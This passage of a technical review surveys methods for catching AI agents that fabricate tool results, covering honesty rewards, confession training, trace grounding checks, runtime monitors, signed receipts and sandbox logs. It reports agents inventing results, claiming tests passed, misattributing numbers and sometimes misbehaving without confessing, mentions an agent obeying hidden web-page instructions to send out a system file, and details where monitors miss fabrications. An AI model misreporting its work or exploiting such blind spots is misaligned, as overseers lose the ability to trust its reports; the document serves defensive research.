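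Kaynar and colleagues' result is better evidence about the effect of reasoning than Advani's, because they tested the same models on the same tasks with and without it. Advani compared eight models that differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI also trained to reason, had the lowest rate, so reasoning alone cannot explain the ranking. However, Kaynar and colleagues' models may have been working in an unfamiliar format when they had no written reasoning, which could have caused some of the extra fabrication.

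Their result is harder to reconcile with Yin and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 models hallucinated more with reasoning switched on. The difference may come from the tasks. Kaynar and colleagues' agents usually had a tool result to examine, and writing about it could help them notice a missing row or an odd value. Yin and colleagues' models had no relevant tool result to examine, and in that situation reasoning may lead a model to a false premise. Qwen3 32B, for example, wrote that it had confirmed the availability of a stock price tool that did not exist. Researchers could test this by switching reasoning on and off in one model across both kinds of task.

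Training a model to reason is different from letting it write more before it answers. The training could make the model more inclined to always answer, while the written reasoning still helps it catch some errors in a given run.

### Rewards for admitting failure

The most direct remedy is to score an honest failure above a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) compares two reward schemes for factual questions. The binary scheme scores both abstentions and false answers −1, so GRPO cannot favour one over the other. The three-way scheme scores an abstention 0 and a false answer −1. Training with the binary scheme quickly reduced abstention to almost zero, while the three-way scheme preserved it. With the three-way scheme, abstention rose on one group of questions and fell on another, so the model did not learn to abstain from everything. These results may not carry over from factual questions to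 failed tool calls.

Yin and colleagues tried to repair their trained model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. When the necessary tool was missing, the better response said so and the worse one contained a made-up tool and output. When the tool was available, the better response used it and the worse one was a refusal.

DPO reduced the hallucination rate from 90.2% to 55.8% when the model had no tools and from 100% to 71.4% when it had an irrelevant tool. Both rates were still higher than before the reasoning training. DPO also lowered the model's score on the tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. Instructing the model not to use tools that were not provided reduced the hallucination rates only to 87.5% and 98.9%.

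Relign, a method Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduced hallucination without making the model less useful, though Yin and colleagues later concluded that this tradeoff is unavoidable. Relign ranks success above failure and failure above a hallucinated result. It also lets the model ask the user for missing information or switch tools instead of making a doubtful tool call. The model first learns from examples of when to use these options, then from ranked pairs of its own actions.

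| Llama 3.1 8B | Before Relign | After Relign |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tool calls | 50.8% | 14.6% |
| Tasks passed | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| Tasks passed without a faulty call affecting the result | 65.3% | 77.2% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer bad requests, not fewer invented results. The difference between the last two rows is more relevant to fabrication. It gives the share of tasks that passed although a faulty call had affected the result, which fell from 17.3% to 10.5%. Nearly two thirds of the test tasks lacked necessary information or suitable tools, which favours a method that teaches the model when not to call a tool, although Relign also improved results on the solvable tasks. The models are now old, and the experiment is mainly interesting as an early example of ranking honest failure above a false result.

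### Graders that see the run and models that confess

Another remedy is to let the grader see what the agent did. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a logged summary can differ from the actual run, so a reward based on the summary can credit work that never happened. It describes Polar, a system that reconstructs the model's output and actions for grading.

Such a grader could easily catch a claim about a test run that never happened. It would probably miss an error like the $32,000 revenue figure, because the trace supports that figure. It also cannot correct a task that defines success wrongly.

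In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate confession after each answer, listing any instructions it had not followed. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and it could not change the answer's score. A model that had invented a test result to satisfy the grader would therefore lose no reward by admitting it.

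In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. Because those cases include ones in which the model behaved well, the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed was higher. The model often confessed even before this training, and the training made its confessions only modestly more honest.

A harness could use a confession to hold back an answer or warn the user, although the confession does not prevent fabrication. This works only if the model has detected the problem. An agent that mistakes part of a table for the whole table will not report the error.

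## Checking answers against the execution trace

A program that reads the execution trace compares the agent's answer with what the tools returned, so it does not rely on the agent to notice its own errors.

### Four checks on one answer

Suppose a user asks an agent for the total value of a shop's orders in March. The agent queries the sales database, which returns four orders worth $120.00, $340.00, $75.50 and $210.00. It then answers, "The March orders came to $754.50, and the largest was $340.00." The orders add up to $745.50, so the agent has swapped two digits.

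The weakest check is whether the trace contains any tool call. An answer that reports a database result passes if the trace contains a database query, so this check catches only agents that never made one.

The program can then check whether the call succeeded. The harness recorded a success status and four rows, so the answer passes this check too. If the query had timed out, any total in the answer would be suspect.

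Next, the program searches the tool results for each stated value. It finds $340.00 but not $754.50. The missing value is suspicious, but the correct total would be missing too, because no single row contains it.

The strongest check is to recompute the total. The program adds the four rows, gets $745.50 and rejects the answer.

Searching the trace for an answer's values and recomputing those values are both grounding checks, which test whether the answer follows from the recorded tool results. Neither can show that those results were complete. The $32,000 revenue figure would pass both checks, even though an agent got it by adding up only half a table.

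Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested two such checks on agents running on small models such as Qwen2.5-7B. One recomputed the agent's total, and the other verified that the agent had made every call the task required. Recomputation caught 60% of failed runs, and the two checks together caught 96%, with no false alarms in 63 sound runs. Dubey had designed the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so a later set of 120 runs is a fairer test. In that set, recomputation caught 54% of failures and the two together caught 93%, again with no false alarms. A statistical monitor for unusual behaviour caught 54% of the failures in the first set but also flagged 17% of the sound runs.

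The check for required calls made a large difference, but someone has to list those calls in advance. A developer can do this for a fixed routine such as processing a refund, but usually not for an open-ended research question.

A success status is also weak evidence that a call worked. Dubey therefore compared each tool result with the formats that the tool can return. This check flagged 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the data the agent received, and none of 1,825 sound runs. A wrong number in the right format still passes, and Dubey concludes that only an outside source can reveal the error.

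### Correct answers without support

Grounding checks can also reject correct answers. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) gave three models tools for listing and reading files, and asked them where functions and classes were defined in 16 public Python projects. An answer passed only if every file path, identifier and number in it appeared in some tool result.

With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in about half of its runs, but none of those answers passed the trace check. The model may have remembered the code from its training data. Consistent with this, the three models' accuracy fell from 52% to 24% as the projects became less popular. An answer could also fail the check just because one path was written in a different form.

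The rule has the opposite problem with refusals, which pass if they contain nothing to check. When Elkoussy and Perez told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence, more answers passed, but for the two larger models most of the additional passes were refusals. A developer who tracks only the share of grounded answers could mistake the increase for better research.

Elkoussy and Perez also had a language model judge whether the trace supported each answer. The model and the rule agreed on 77.6% of runs, but because both rejected most answers, they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09.

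### Real numbers from the wrong place

A value can appear in the tool results without supporting the agent's claim. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numbers from research papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that checked only whether a value was present accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

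Their own checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to the same value in the agent's files. It repeats the comparison for ten slightly different values, and certifies the reported number only if it matches better than all ten and the match is strong enough. In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify it.

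Human reviewers confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified. However, the checker certified only 23% of all the numbers, and the reviewers traced most of the others to a proper source. An uncertified number therefore needs further checking, but it is probably not fabricated.

Recent models make the same kind of error. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash about company filings. Between 95% and 99% of the models' numbers passed a check of digits and arithmetic against the source. When asked how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing as the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

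Such errors, in which the number passes the check but refers to the wrong company, period, unit or quantity, made up 68% to 82% of failing claims, depending on the model. These figures include cases where the arithmetic was correct but the result differed from the answer key. Without those cases, the range is 54% to 72%.

A stricter grounding check can require the agent to name the source of each number. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), a system for trading agents, compares each number with the specific call, field or run the agent cites. A matching value from another run does not count. For a calculated figure, the system also requires evidence for each input. An agent can pass these checks and still use the wrong unit or misinterpret the figure.

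### Gurram's validator

Gurram's validator also tests whether the agent asked the tools for the right thing. It has four parts:

| Part | What the validator checks |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent executed every call the task required, in the right order where order matters |
| Parameters | Each of those calls used the right arguments, such as the city and date |
| State | The agent made exactly the changes the task required, if it required any |
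| Answer | The answer includes every required value, and its values come from the correct tool results, the user's request or simple calculations |

A run counts as correct only if it passes every part of the validator that applies. For example, in the runs where Gurram secretly changed the city in a weather query, the validator rejects an answer that gives the other city's temperature. A simple grounding check would pass that answer because the temperature is in a tool result.

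The validator needs the correct calls and their results. Gurram's tools were simulated, so a program could rerun their calls, and it reproduced all 10,396 recorded results it tested. The benchmark's stored list of correct calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks, so Gurram worked out the required calls from the requests instead.

Gurram had earlier scored answers by text matching, which compared each answer with a short description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". An answer could pass by sharing a single word with the description. On the same 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% under text matching and 5.6% under the validator. The model had executed no tool in 94% of these runs, but text matching could still accept an invented forecast because it contained the word "Mumbai". The 5.6% score is partly due to the harness, which dropped the model's tool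 requests.

The validator also changed the ranking of the models. o3-mini had the second-lowest score of seven models under text matching and the highest under the validator, although it had only 35 runs.

Gurram then compared the validator with three people who labelled a sample of runs. On the 85 runs that the validator could grade, its kappa with their majority label was 0.53, only moderate agreement. The people agreed with one another much more closely, with kappas of 0.85 to 0.95. But they had seen only the task descriptions, so they could agree on a plausible answer without knowing what the tools had returned.

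The validator and the majority disagreed on 18 runs. Gurram checked these against the replayed tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases, supported the people in none, and were ambiguous in two. In eight of the 18 runs, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. In four others, the agent had correctly declined to do something, such as book an occupied time slot, and the people had marked it wrong. The review is good evidence that the people lacked the information they needed, but weaker evidence that the validator is accurate, because one reviewer judged the cases using the same tool results as the validator.

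Grading only the answer can also hide the effect of a fault. When Gurram changed one argument in the agent's first call, the share of runs the validator marked wrong rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The share marked wrong by three LLM judges, which compared the answers with the task descriptions, rose only from 67.2% to 69.7%. Under text matching, the agents appeared to improve slightly.

### A monitor that mostly withheld answers

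The validator is useful for testing agents, but most live services have no simulator that can supply the right result. Gurram also built a runtime monitor that needs only the trace, uses no language model, and takes about 7 microseconds per run. The monitor withholds the answer after a second failed or invalid call, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. It also logs expressions of uncertainty in the agent's reasoning, but does not act on them.

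In a test on 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor cut the share of tasks with a wrong answer, as measured by text matching, from 55.8% to 32.8%. It did this by withholding the answer on a third of the tasks. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have cut the share to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing the right answers to withhold.

Even that small advantage disappeared when the validator graded the answers. The monitor withheld answers on 186 of the 475 tasks the validator could grade. In a comparison run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong. Withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones, since the agent got 70% of all the tasks wrong. The number of correct answers fell from 144 without the monitor to 41 with it, although some of this drop reflects ordinary variation between runs.

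The search for unsupported numbers performed worst, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers. When answers were graded by text matching, only 24% of those it withheld were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers.

The monitor also could not catch answers given without any tool call, because it had no tool results to compare them with. Checking whether the agent had made a call, the weakest of the four checks, would have caught many of these.

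### A monitor that sends answers back

Kaynar and colleagues' Monitor gives the agent a chance to correct its answer. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents it supervised. Once a tool error has appeared, Sonnet reviews every further step and can send the agent up to five instructions, for example to stop repeating a call that cannot succeed. When the agent submits its answer, the Monitor checks it in up to four stages:

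| Stage | What the Monitor does | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and objects if it finds none | Code |
| Restatement | Asks the agent to restate its result if the answer contains no value to check | Code |
| Recomputation | Recalculates a sum, average or count from the retrieved rows and objects if the answer differs | Code |
| Drift | Checks whether the agent answered a different question from the one the user asked | Language model |

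The Monitor recomputes totals before the grounding stage can reject an answer, so it does not reject a correct total because no row contains it. In the March orders example, the grounding stage could pass the wrong answer because that answer also contains the genuine figure of $340.00, but the recomputation stage would catch the error. If an answer is rejected, the agent can revise it and resubmit it once.

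Kaynar and colleagues ran the Monitor on the same tasks and faults as their original experiment:

| Outcome | No Monitor | Monitor without the drift stage | Full Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

Correct answers became more common as fabrication fell, so the Monitor did more than make agents give up. The two Llama models improved most, and the larger one went from 33% to 55% correct. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer correct answers, with its share falling by 5.7 points even though its fabrication rate fell by 6.9. Some of the overall gain probably came from Sonnet's advice during the run. This supervision added substantial overhead, averaging 6.4 extra model calls in runs where the agent took about 11 steps.

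The Monitor barely reduced fabrication when a tool returned partial data, the fault that caused the most fabrication. The rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and it did not fall at all without the drift stage. The Monitor activates after an error, but a shortened table arrives with a success status, so the Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Activating it earlier would not have been enough, because the recomputation stage uses the same incomplete rows as the agent.

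An early version of the Monitor used a language model to judge whether the answer was fabricated. The model flagged 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. It did not have the right answer and often could not work it out, so it was guessing whether the agent was right. Kaynar and colleagues therefore used code to make this decision instead, and instructed the language model in the drift stage not to judge fabrication or arithmetic.

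The recomputation code also flagged some correct answers as wrong because it incorrectly parsed tasks that asked for a derived figure, such as a converted total.

### A line that declares failure

A harness can also have the agent report whether a tool call worked. Sethi and colleagues added a system prompt instruction requiring the agent to begin its answer with "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The agent had to write FAILED if the tool returned no usable value, and the instruction listed examples such as an empty result, a redacted value and unreadable text.

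This instruction cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%, or from 97 to 6 of the 688 items. The answers improved on 92 items and got worse on one. It also worked with the prompts of other software libraries, though less completely. The rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's prompt and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. With CrewAI's prompt, it fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the subject areas that Sethi and colleagues had held back for testing.

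A harness can read the line with a simple text search. When the agent wrote FAILED, the judge labelled 99.69% to 99.89% of its answers honest reports. When the agent left out the line, 45.8% to 49.1% of its answers were fabrications, so a missing line is a good reason to withhold an answer.

These figures do not show whether a user can trust an answer marked OK. Every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so OK was always wrong. An agent that always wrote FAILED, even after successful calls, would have done just as well. Researchers would need to include tool results that contain the requested value to measure how often OK is right and how often agents reject good data.

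Partial data could also make the status line wrong. An agent that mistakes half a table for the whole table would probably write OK. Even when the agent correctly writes FAILED, it can give a false reason for the failure, as Sethi and colleagues saw in some answers.

### Why only one monitor helped

Gurram's monitor and the one built by Kaynar and colleagues both compare numbers in the answer with the tool results. When Gurram's monitor finds a problem, it withholds the answer, so a false alarm keeps a correct answer from the user. The other monitor returns the answer to the agent, which can defend a correct result or look for a better one. Kaynar and colleagues had also given every task a second way to find the answer, so the agent often had somewhere else to look.

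An experiment by Dubey supports this explanation. Dubey took 55 runs with wrong answers and restarted each one from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. Retrying without a hint fixed 16% of the runs. Telling the agent which check had failed, but not the correct value, fixed 45%. More detailed hints, about half of which contained the correct total, fixed 36%, so the agents did not need the answer to recover.

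Gurram's monitor also depended on a fault in the harness. Its more accurate part counted failed calls, many of which happened because the harness had not shown the agent what arguments each tool accepted. When Gurram supplied this information, that part of the monitor acted in only 2.7% of runs, and the monitor as a whole did worse than random abstention.

The two studies used different agents and tasks, so their results do not show how much each difference between the monitors contributed. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor also had a stronger model to guide the agent, while Gurram's did not.

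### Missing records and records the agent wrote

These checks depend on a complete trace. If the harness fails to record a call, a genuine value from that call will look invented. Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not treat a number as fabricated just because it is missing from the files, since the agent may have computed it without saving it.

Missing records can also make agents look better. For 12,673 of the runs that Gurram graded, only the final answer and the number of steps remained, so the validator could check only the values in the answer. On a set of 1,040 runs that Gurram graded both ways, this reduced check accepted 49.4%, while the full validator accepted 41.5%.

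A trace that records every tool call can still lack information that matters in a dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history that shows an agent sent a message but may not show which user request authorised the recipient, or whether the message contained private data.

The strength of a record as evidence also depends on who wrote it. The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes between records that the harness produces during a run, judgements that a person or model adds later, and the agent's own statements, which it treats as the weakest evidence. These statements include the retrieval status line and any explanation the agent gives of how it reached its answer. The harness's record is stronger evidence if nobody has altered it.

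An agent that can write files can blur this distinction. Suppose it saves "March total: $754.50" to a file and later opens the file with a tool. The harness will accurately record a tool result containing $754.50, and a program that searches the trace for this value will find it. *Vibe-Trading* prevents this by rejecting as evidence any file that the model has written or edited, even if the file matches genuine output.

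Alfaqeeh and colleagues exclude the agent's paper, notes and code as evidence, but accept data files and logs from its working folder. If a program written by the agent put an invented number in one of those files, their checker could certify it, because it doesn't check how each value got there.

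## Signed receipts and sandbox logs

An agent cannot add an invented tool call to a record that only the harness can write, but the user still has to trust the harness. A program that runs outside both the agent and the harness can expose errors by either.

### What a receipt contains

In March 2026, Basu described a system called NabaOS in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. Its harness writes a receipt for every tool call. Suppose a user asks how many messages Alice has sent, and the agent's email search returns three. The receipt would contain these fields, plus the signature itself:

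| Field | Content in this example | Does the printed signature formula cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code for this call | Yes |
| Tool name | "email_search" | Yes |
| Input hash | A fingerprint of the search terms | Yes |
| Output hash | A fingerprint of everything the tool returned | Yes |
| Result count | 3 | No |
| Facts | Sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" | No |
| Time of the call | A timestamp in milliseconds | Yes |
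| Duration | 150 milliseconds | No |

A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice nobody can find different data that produces the same hash. Anyone who has kept the raw search output can therefore check it against the output hash to confirm that the tool returned it.

The signature is an HMAC, or hash-based message authentication code. The harness combines the covered fields with a secret key and hashes the result. A program checks a receipt by repeating the calculation with the same key and comparing the two codes. The codes will differ if someone has changed a covered field or made the receipt without the key. The model never sees the key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for a search that did not run.

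A valid HMAC shows that someone with the key signed these fields, but not that the fields are true. It also has limited use in a dispute, because anyone who can check an HMAC has the key and could have forged it. Public-key signatures avoid the second problem, because the signer keeps a private key and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key that cannot create signatures.

Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula leaves out both the count and the facts. A program with access to the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. The developers could fix this by signing every field. Until then, a checker would have to recount the messages in the raw output, which the signature protects through a hash.

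### Matching a claim to a receipt

NabaOS gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. It also instructs the model to list the factual claims in its answer, with the receipt and kind of support for each. The kinds of support come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies sources of knowledge. They include direct observation, inference, outside testimony and absence. Basu adds a category for claims with no support.

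Suppose the agent answers, "Alice sent you five messages about the deadline, and she seems worried." It should label the count as a direct observation and cite the receipt for the search. The checking program finds that receipt, verifies its signature, and rejects the count because the receipt records three messages. It can also compare "about the deadline" with the recorded subject. Alice's worry is an inference, so the program can only confirm that the search found messages from her.

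If the agent had cited a search that never ran, the program would have found no receipt with that identifier. If the agent had said that Alice sent nothing, the count of three would have contradicted that claim.

Like the total of the March orders, a correct count may not appear in any single receipt. If a search of another folder had found two more messages, the program would have to add the counts and check that no message appeared in both searches.

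### The NabaOS benchmark

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 constructed responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 1,200 contained inserted errors, 200 for each of six error types.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Call that never took place | 94.2% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
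| Source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS raised a false alarm on 4% of the 600 responses without errors. Checking a response against its receipts took less than 15 milliseconds.

Basu created the invented-call errors by inserting an identifier that matched no call, and describes the check for them as deterministic. A program that looks up every identifier should find all of them, yet NabaOS missed 5.8%. Basu does not explain the misses, but if the lookup works as described, they must have happened earlier, perhaps because the program failed to extract the identifier from the response. Missing labels are another possible cause, since models followed the labelling instruction in only 85% to 92% of responses.

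Invented calls may also be harder to detect in real use. An agent that makes up a search result might give no identifier, or might cite the genuine receipt of a different call. The benchmark does not show how often NabaOS would catch either case.

The low rate for invented sources is also odd. Basu attributes it to problems refetching the cited pages, such as blocked requests. But the inserted error was a source the agent had never fetched, so the harness could have detected it from the missing receipt.

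The overall detection rate does not match the rates for each type either. With 200 responses of each type, the six rates average about 87%, but Basu reports 91% overall. Each response counts for half a percentage point, so none of the six rates is possible from a single pass through 200 responses. Basu also names the wrong authors for zkAgent, one of the main systems the preprint criticises. The preprint is a useful description of how receipts work, but its detection rates need independent confirmation.

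### Receipts from a separate program

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a system in which a separate program passes calls between the agent and its tools and signs a receipt for each call with a private key. The receipt records whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded, so a rejected or failed call cannot support a claim of success. A small classifier then looks for claims of completed actions in the agent's reply, so the model does not need to label them. For each claim, the system looks for a receipt for a successful call with the same kind of action and target, such as the file the agent named.

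In a November 2026 test on 60 replies from two small open-weight models, Gemma 4 E4B and Nemotron 3.5 30B, the system caught 25 of 26 false claims. It also wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 sound replies. Seven of these were honest reports of failed attempts. Most of the others involved tool names the system did not recognise, such as "execute_sql".

Maxwell accepts these false alarms because a flagged reply only makes the agent try again. But an agent that has honestly reported a failure has nothing to correct, and repeated objections could push it towards a worse answer.

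The signature check rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered. The system's errors came from interpreting the agent's prose. Mistral NeMo 12B, a language model given the list of executed calls, judged the same replies. It caught all 26 false claims but also wrongly flagged 12 sound replies. Maxwell's system was faster, typically taking 9 milliseconds compared with 72.

The signing program records only calls that pass through it, so an agent that also has direct access to a command line can act without leaving a receipt. A validly signed receipt can also contain a false result if the tool wrongly reported success.

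Some model providers already sign parts of an agent's output. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks, and Google signs reasoning and tool calls from Gemini 3. These signatures let each company check that a developer has sent the text back unchanged. They do not give outsiders proof of where the text came from, and a signed tool call does not show that the harness ran the tool.

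### Missing entries

A missing receipt proves that no call took place only if the harness records every call. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A company's signed log shows that its agent sent three external emails with attachments, but the mail server recorded four from the agent's account. Every signature in the log is valid. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route the log does not cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The two records show that an email is missing from the log, but they do not show which explanation is right.

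In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain unless someone recalculates every hash after it. Storing the latest hash with an outside party makes that recalculation detectable too. But the chain can still be intact if the harness never wrote an entry or wrote a false one, so an intact chain doesn't prove that the log is complete or accurate.

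The September 2026 study *Hearsay* tested this by making a harness falsify its own record. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. Its hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, but a separate log kept outside the harness exposed the falsification every time.

Harnesses also lose log entries without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, accepts only one tool call per turn. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

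The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Wang and colleagues' survey similarly found that the 71 works it covered rarely reported protection against tampering.

### Recording the agent from outside

A sandbox can record what an agent does without relying on the agent or its harness. A process log lists each program that started, its arguments and its exit code, which is the number a program returns when it finishes. A file log lists the files the programs opened or changed, and a network log lists their connections. If an agent claims that all 215 tests passed but a complete process log contains no test command, the tests did not run. If the test program returned a nonzero exit code, it did not finish successfully.

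*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records these events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through the kernel to start other programs, open files or connect to a network, so an agent cannot avoid the record by switching tools. AgentSight also captures the agent's exchanges with the model in unencrypted form. It links each model response to later actions by checking which program started which, how soon the action followed, and whether names from the response appear in the action.

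Recording with AgentSight increased the running time of three Claude Code programming tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times in each condition, so small differences could be due to chance. In one demonstration, AgentSight recorded an agent following hidden instructions on a web page and sending a system file to an outside server. In another, it detected an agent that kept repeating a failed search. Zheng and colleagues did not test AgentSight on fabricated tool results.

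Actions are harder to link to an agent when they happen later. An agent might schedule a script to run in an hour and then exit. The operating system's scheduler will start the script, so a log limited to programs the agent started won't include it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) addresses this by labeling the files the agent writes and passing the label to any program that later opens them.

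This increased the running time of three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine. Bao and colleagues traced two delayed attacks back to the model responses that started them. They have not measured how often the labels miss a connection or create a false one.

*Hearsay* provides better evidence on accuracy. Its sandbox logged all traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. A program then compared this log with the harness's record. Material found only in the sandbox log suggested that the harness had omitted something, while material found only in the harness's record suggested an invention or a change.

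In 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the program compared the records with the outside log, using rules fixed before the runs began. It detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the unaltered records. The log took up 2.78 times as much space as the records. In an earlier test, the program detected 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, until the researchers added exceptions that they had written after seeing some of those records.

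These tests measured errors in the harness's record, not in the agent's answers. The outside log is a more reliable trace, but a checker still has to compare the agent's answer with it.

When the harness changed failing test output to a pass before the agent saw it, the logged model traffic also contained the false pass. The test program's exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

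An exit code would not expose every false report. Suppose a test run ends with 212 passes and 3 failures, and the agent blames the failures on a network fault. The process log shows that the tests ran and that some failed, but it contains no evidence about the cause.

### Snapshots and repeated commands

A snapshot records the files in a sandbox at one moment, often with a hash of each. Comparing snapshots from before and after a run shows which files the agent added, changed or deleted. If the agent says it saved a test log but the second snapshot contains no new file, the claim is probably false. The file log can show whether the agent created the file and something later deleted it.

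A checker can also restore the earlier snapshot, rerun a command and compare the output with what the agent reported. This can expose an invented test result even if nobody kept the original output. NabaOS repeats calculations this way when it has no receipts for an agent's individual steps.

A repeated run can give a different result even if the agent reported the original accurately, because programs may use the current time, random numbers or data from a website that has since changed. Even a reliable test suite may print a different running time on each run, so the checker should compare only the numbers of passed and failed tests. If a test passes only some of the time, one repeat cannot show whether it passed in the original run.

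Some commands are also unsafe to repeat. Rerunning a payment command could charge the customer twice unless the sandbox simulates the payment service.

Repeating everything can take as much computation as the original work. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (2025) describes a method that uses less computation by checking only a sample, and ways to handle common causes of varying results. Sampling can detect a system that often returns wrong results, but it may miss a single invented one.

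### Remote services

When an agent asks a bank to transfer money, the transfer happens on the bank's computers, so a snapshot of the agent's sandbox cannot show whether the money moved. A local log can show that the agent contacted the bank and may contain the reply, but the best evidence of the transfer is the bank's transaction record.

If an outsider cannot get that record, a notarised copy of the exchange can at least show what the bank's server replied. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which a third party, the notary, takes part in the encrypted connection without seeing its contents. The notary signs a commitment, a code that fixes the contents of the exchange without revealing them. The agent's operator can later reveal selected parts, which anyone can check against the signature. The remote service does not have to change its software.

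Grigor and colleagues timed calls to language models with and without notarisation. With notarisation, the first call in a session took 16% to 77% longer than a direct call. By the 32nd message, notarised calls took about two to eight times as long, because each one had to send the whole conversation so far.

This method relies on an honest notary and an accurate server. If the bank's server confirms a transfer that never went through, the notarised copy will contain the false confirmation. The operator can also withhold exchanges that contradict the agent's account.

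### Proofs about the computation

Some systems try to prove that a model or program ran correctly. A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular output from a given input, without revealing private information such as the model's parameters. This would let a customer detect when a company substitutes a cheaper model.

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves that each tool result came from an authenticated web connection or a verified program run, so a company that hosts the tools cannot make up their output. The proof for one coding-assistant run took 99.74 seconds to create and 0.28 seconds to check. In a separate test on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, creating a proof took 0.40 seconds per token.

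Complete proofs take longer for larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the time at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. The paper proposes checking randomly chosen paths through the computation instead, which takes milliseconds but gives statistical evidence rather than a complete proof.

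Hardware attestation is usually much faster. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the processor runs software in encrypted memory that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. It also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, using a key traceable to the manufacturer. A remote user can compare this measurement with the one expected for the harness. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a combined check of the main processor and the graphics processor took about 1.2 seconds.

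Attestation reduces the need to trust the company running the harness, but it does not show that the harness is free of faults. An attested copy of SWE-agent could still leave rejected tool calls out of its record.

Grigor and colleagues compared the approximate running costs of these methods and the parties a user has to trust:

| Method | What the user has to trust | Running time compared with no proof |
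|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | The manufacturer and the protected environment | 1 to 1.3 times |
| Notarised web exchange | The notary and the remote server | 2 to 5 times |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics behind the proof | 100 to 10,000 times |

A correctly computed answer can still be false. In the email example, the model received three messages and wrote "five". A proof of inference would show that this model wrote "five" after receiving that input. zkAgent could also prove that the search returned three messages, but someone would still have to compare the two numbers.

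### Private data in the logs

The most informative logs are also the most sensitive. AgentSight captures model traffic in unencrypted form, so its records can include customers' emails, confidential files and passwords. Storing only hashes reduces the risk, but an attacker can still recover predictable values by guessing. For example, anyone with an unkeyed hash of a four-digit code can hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match.

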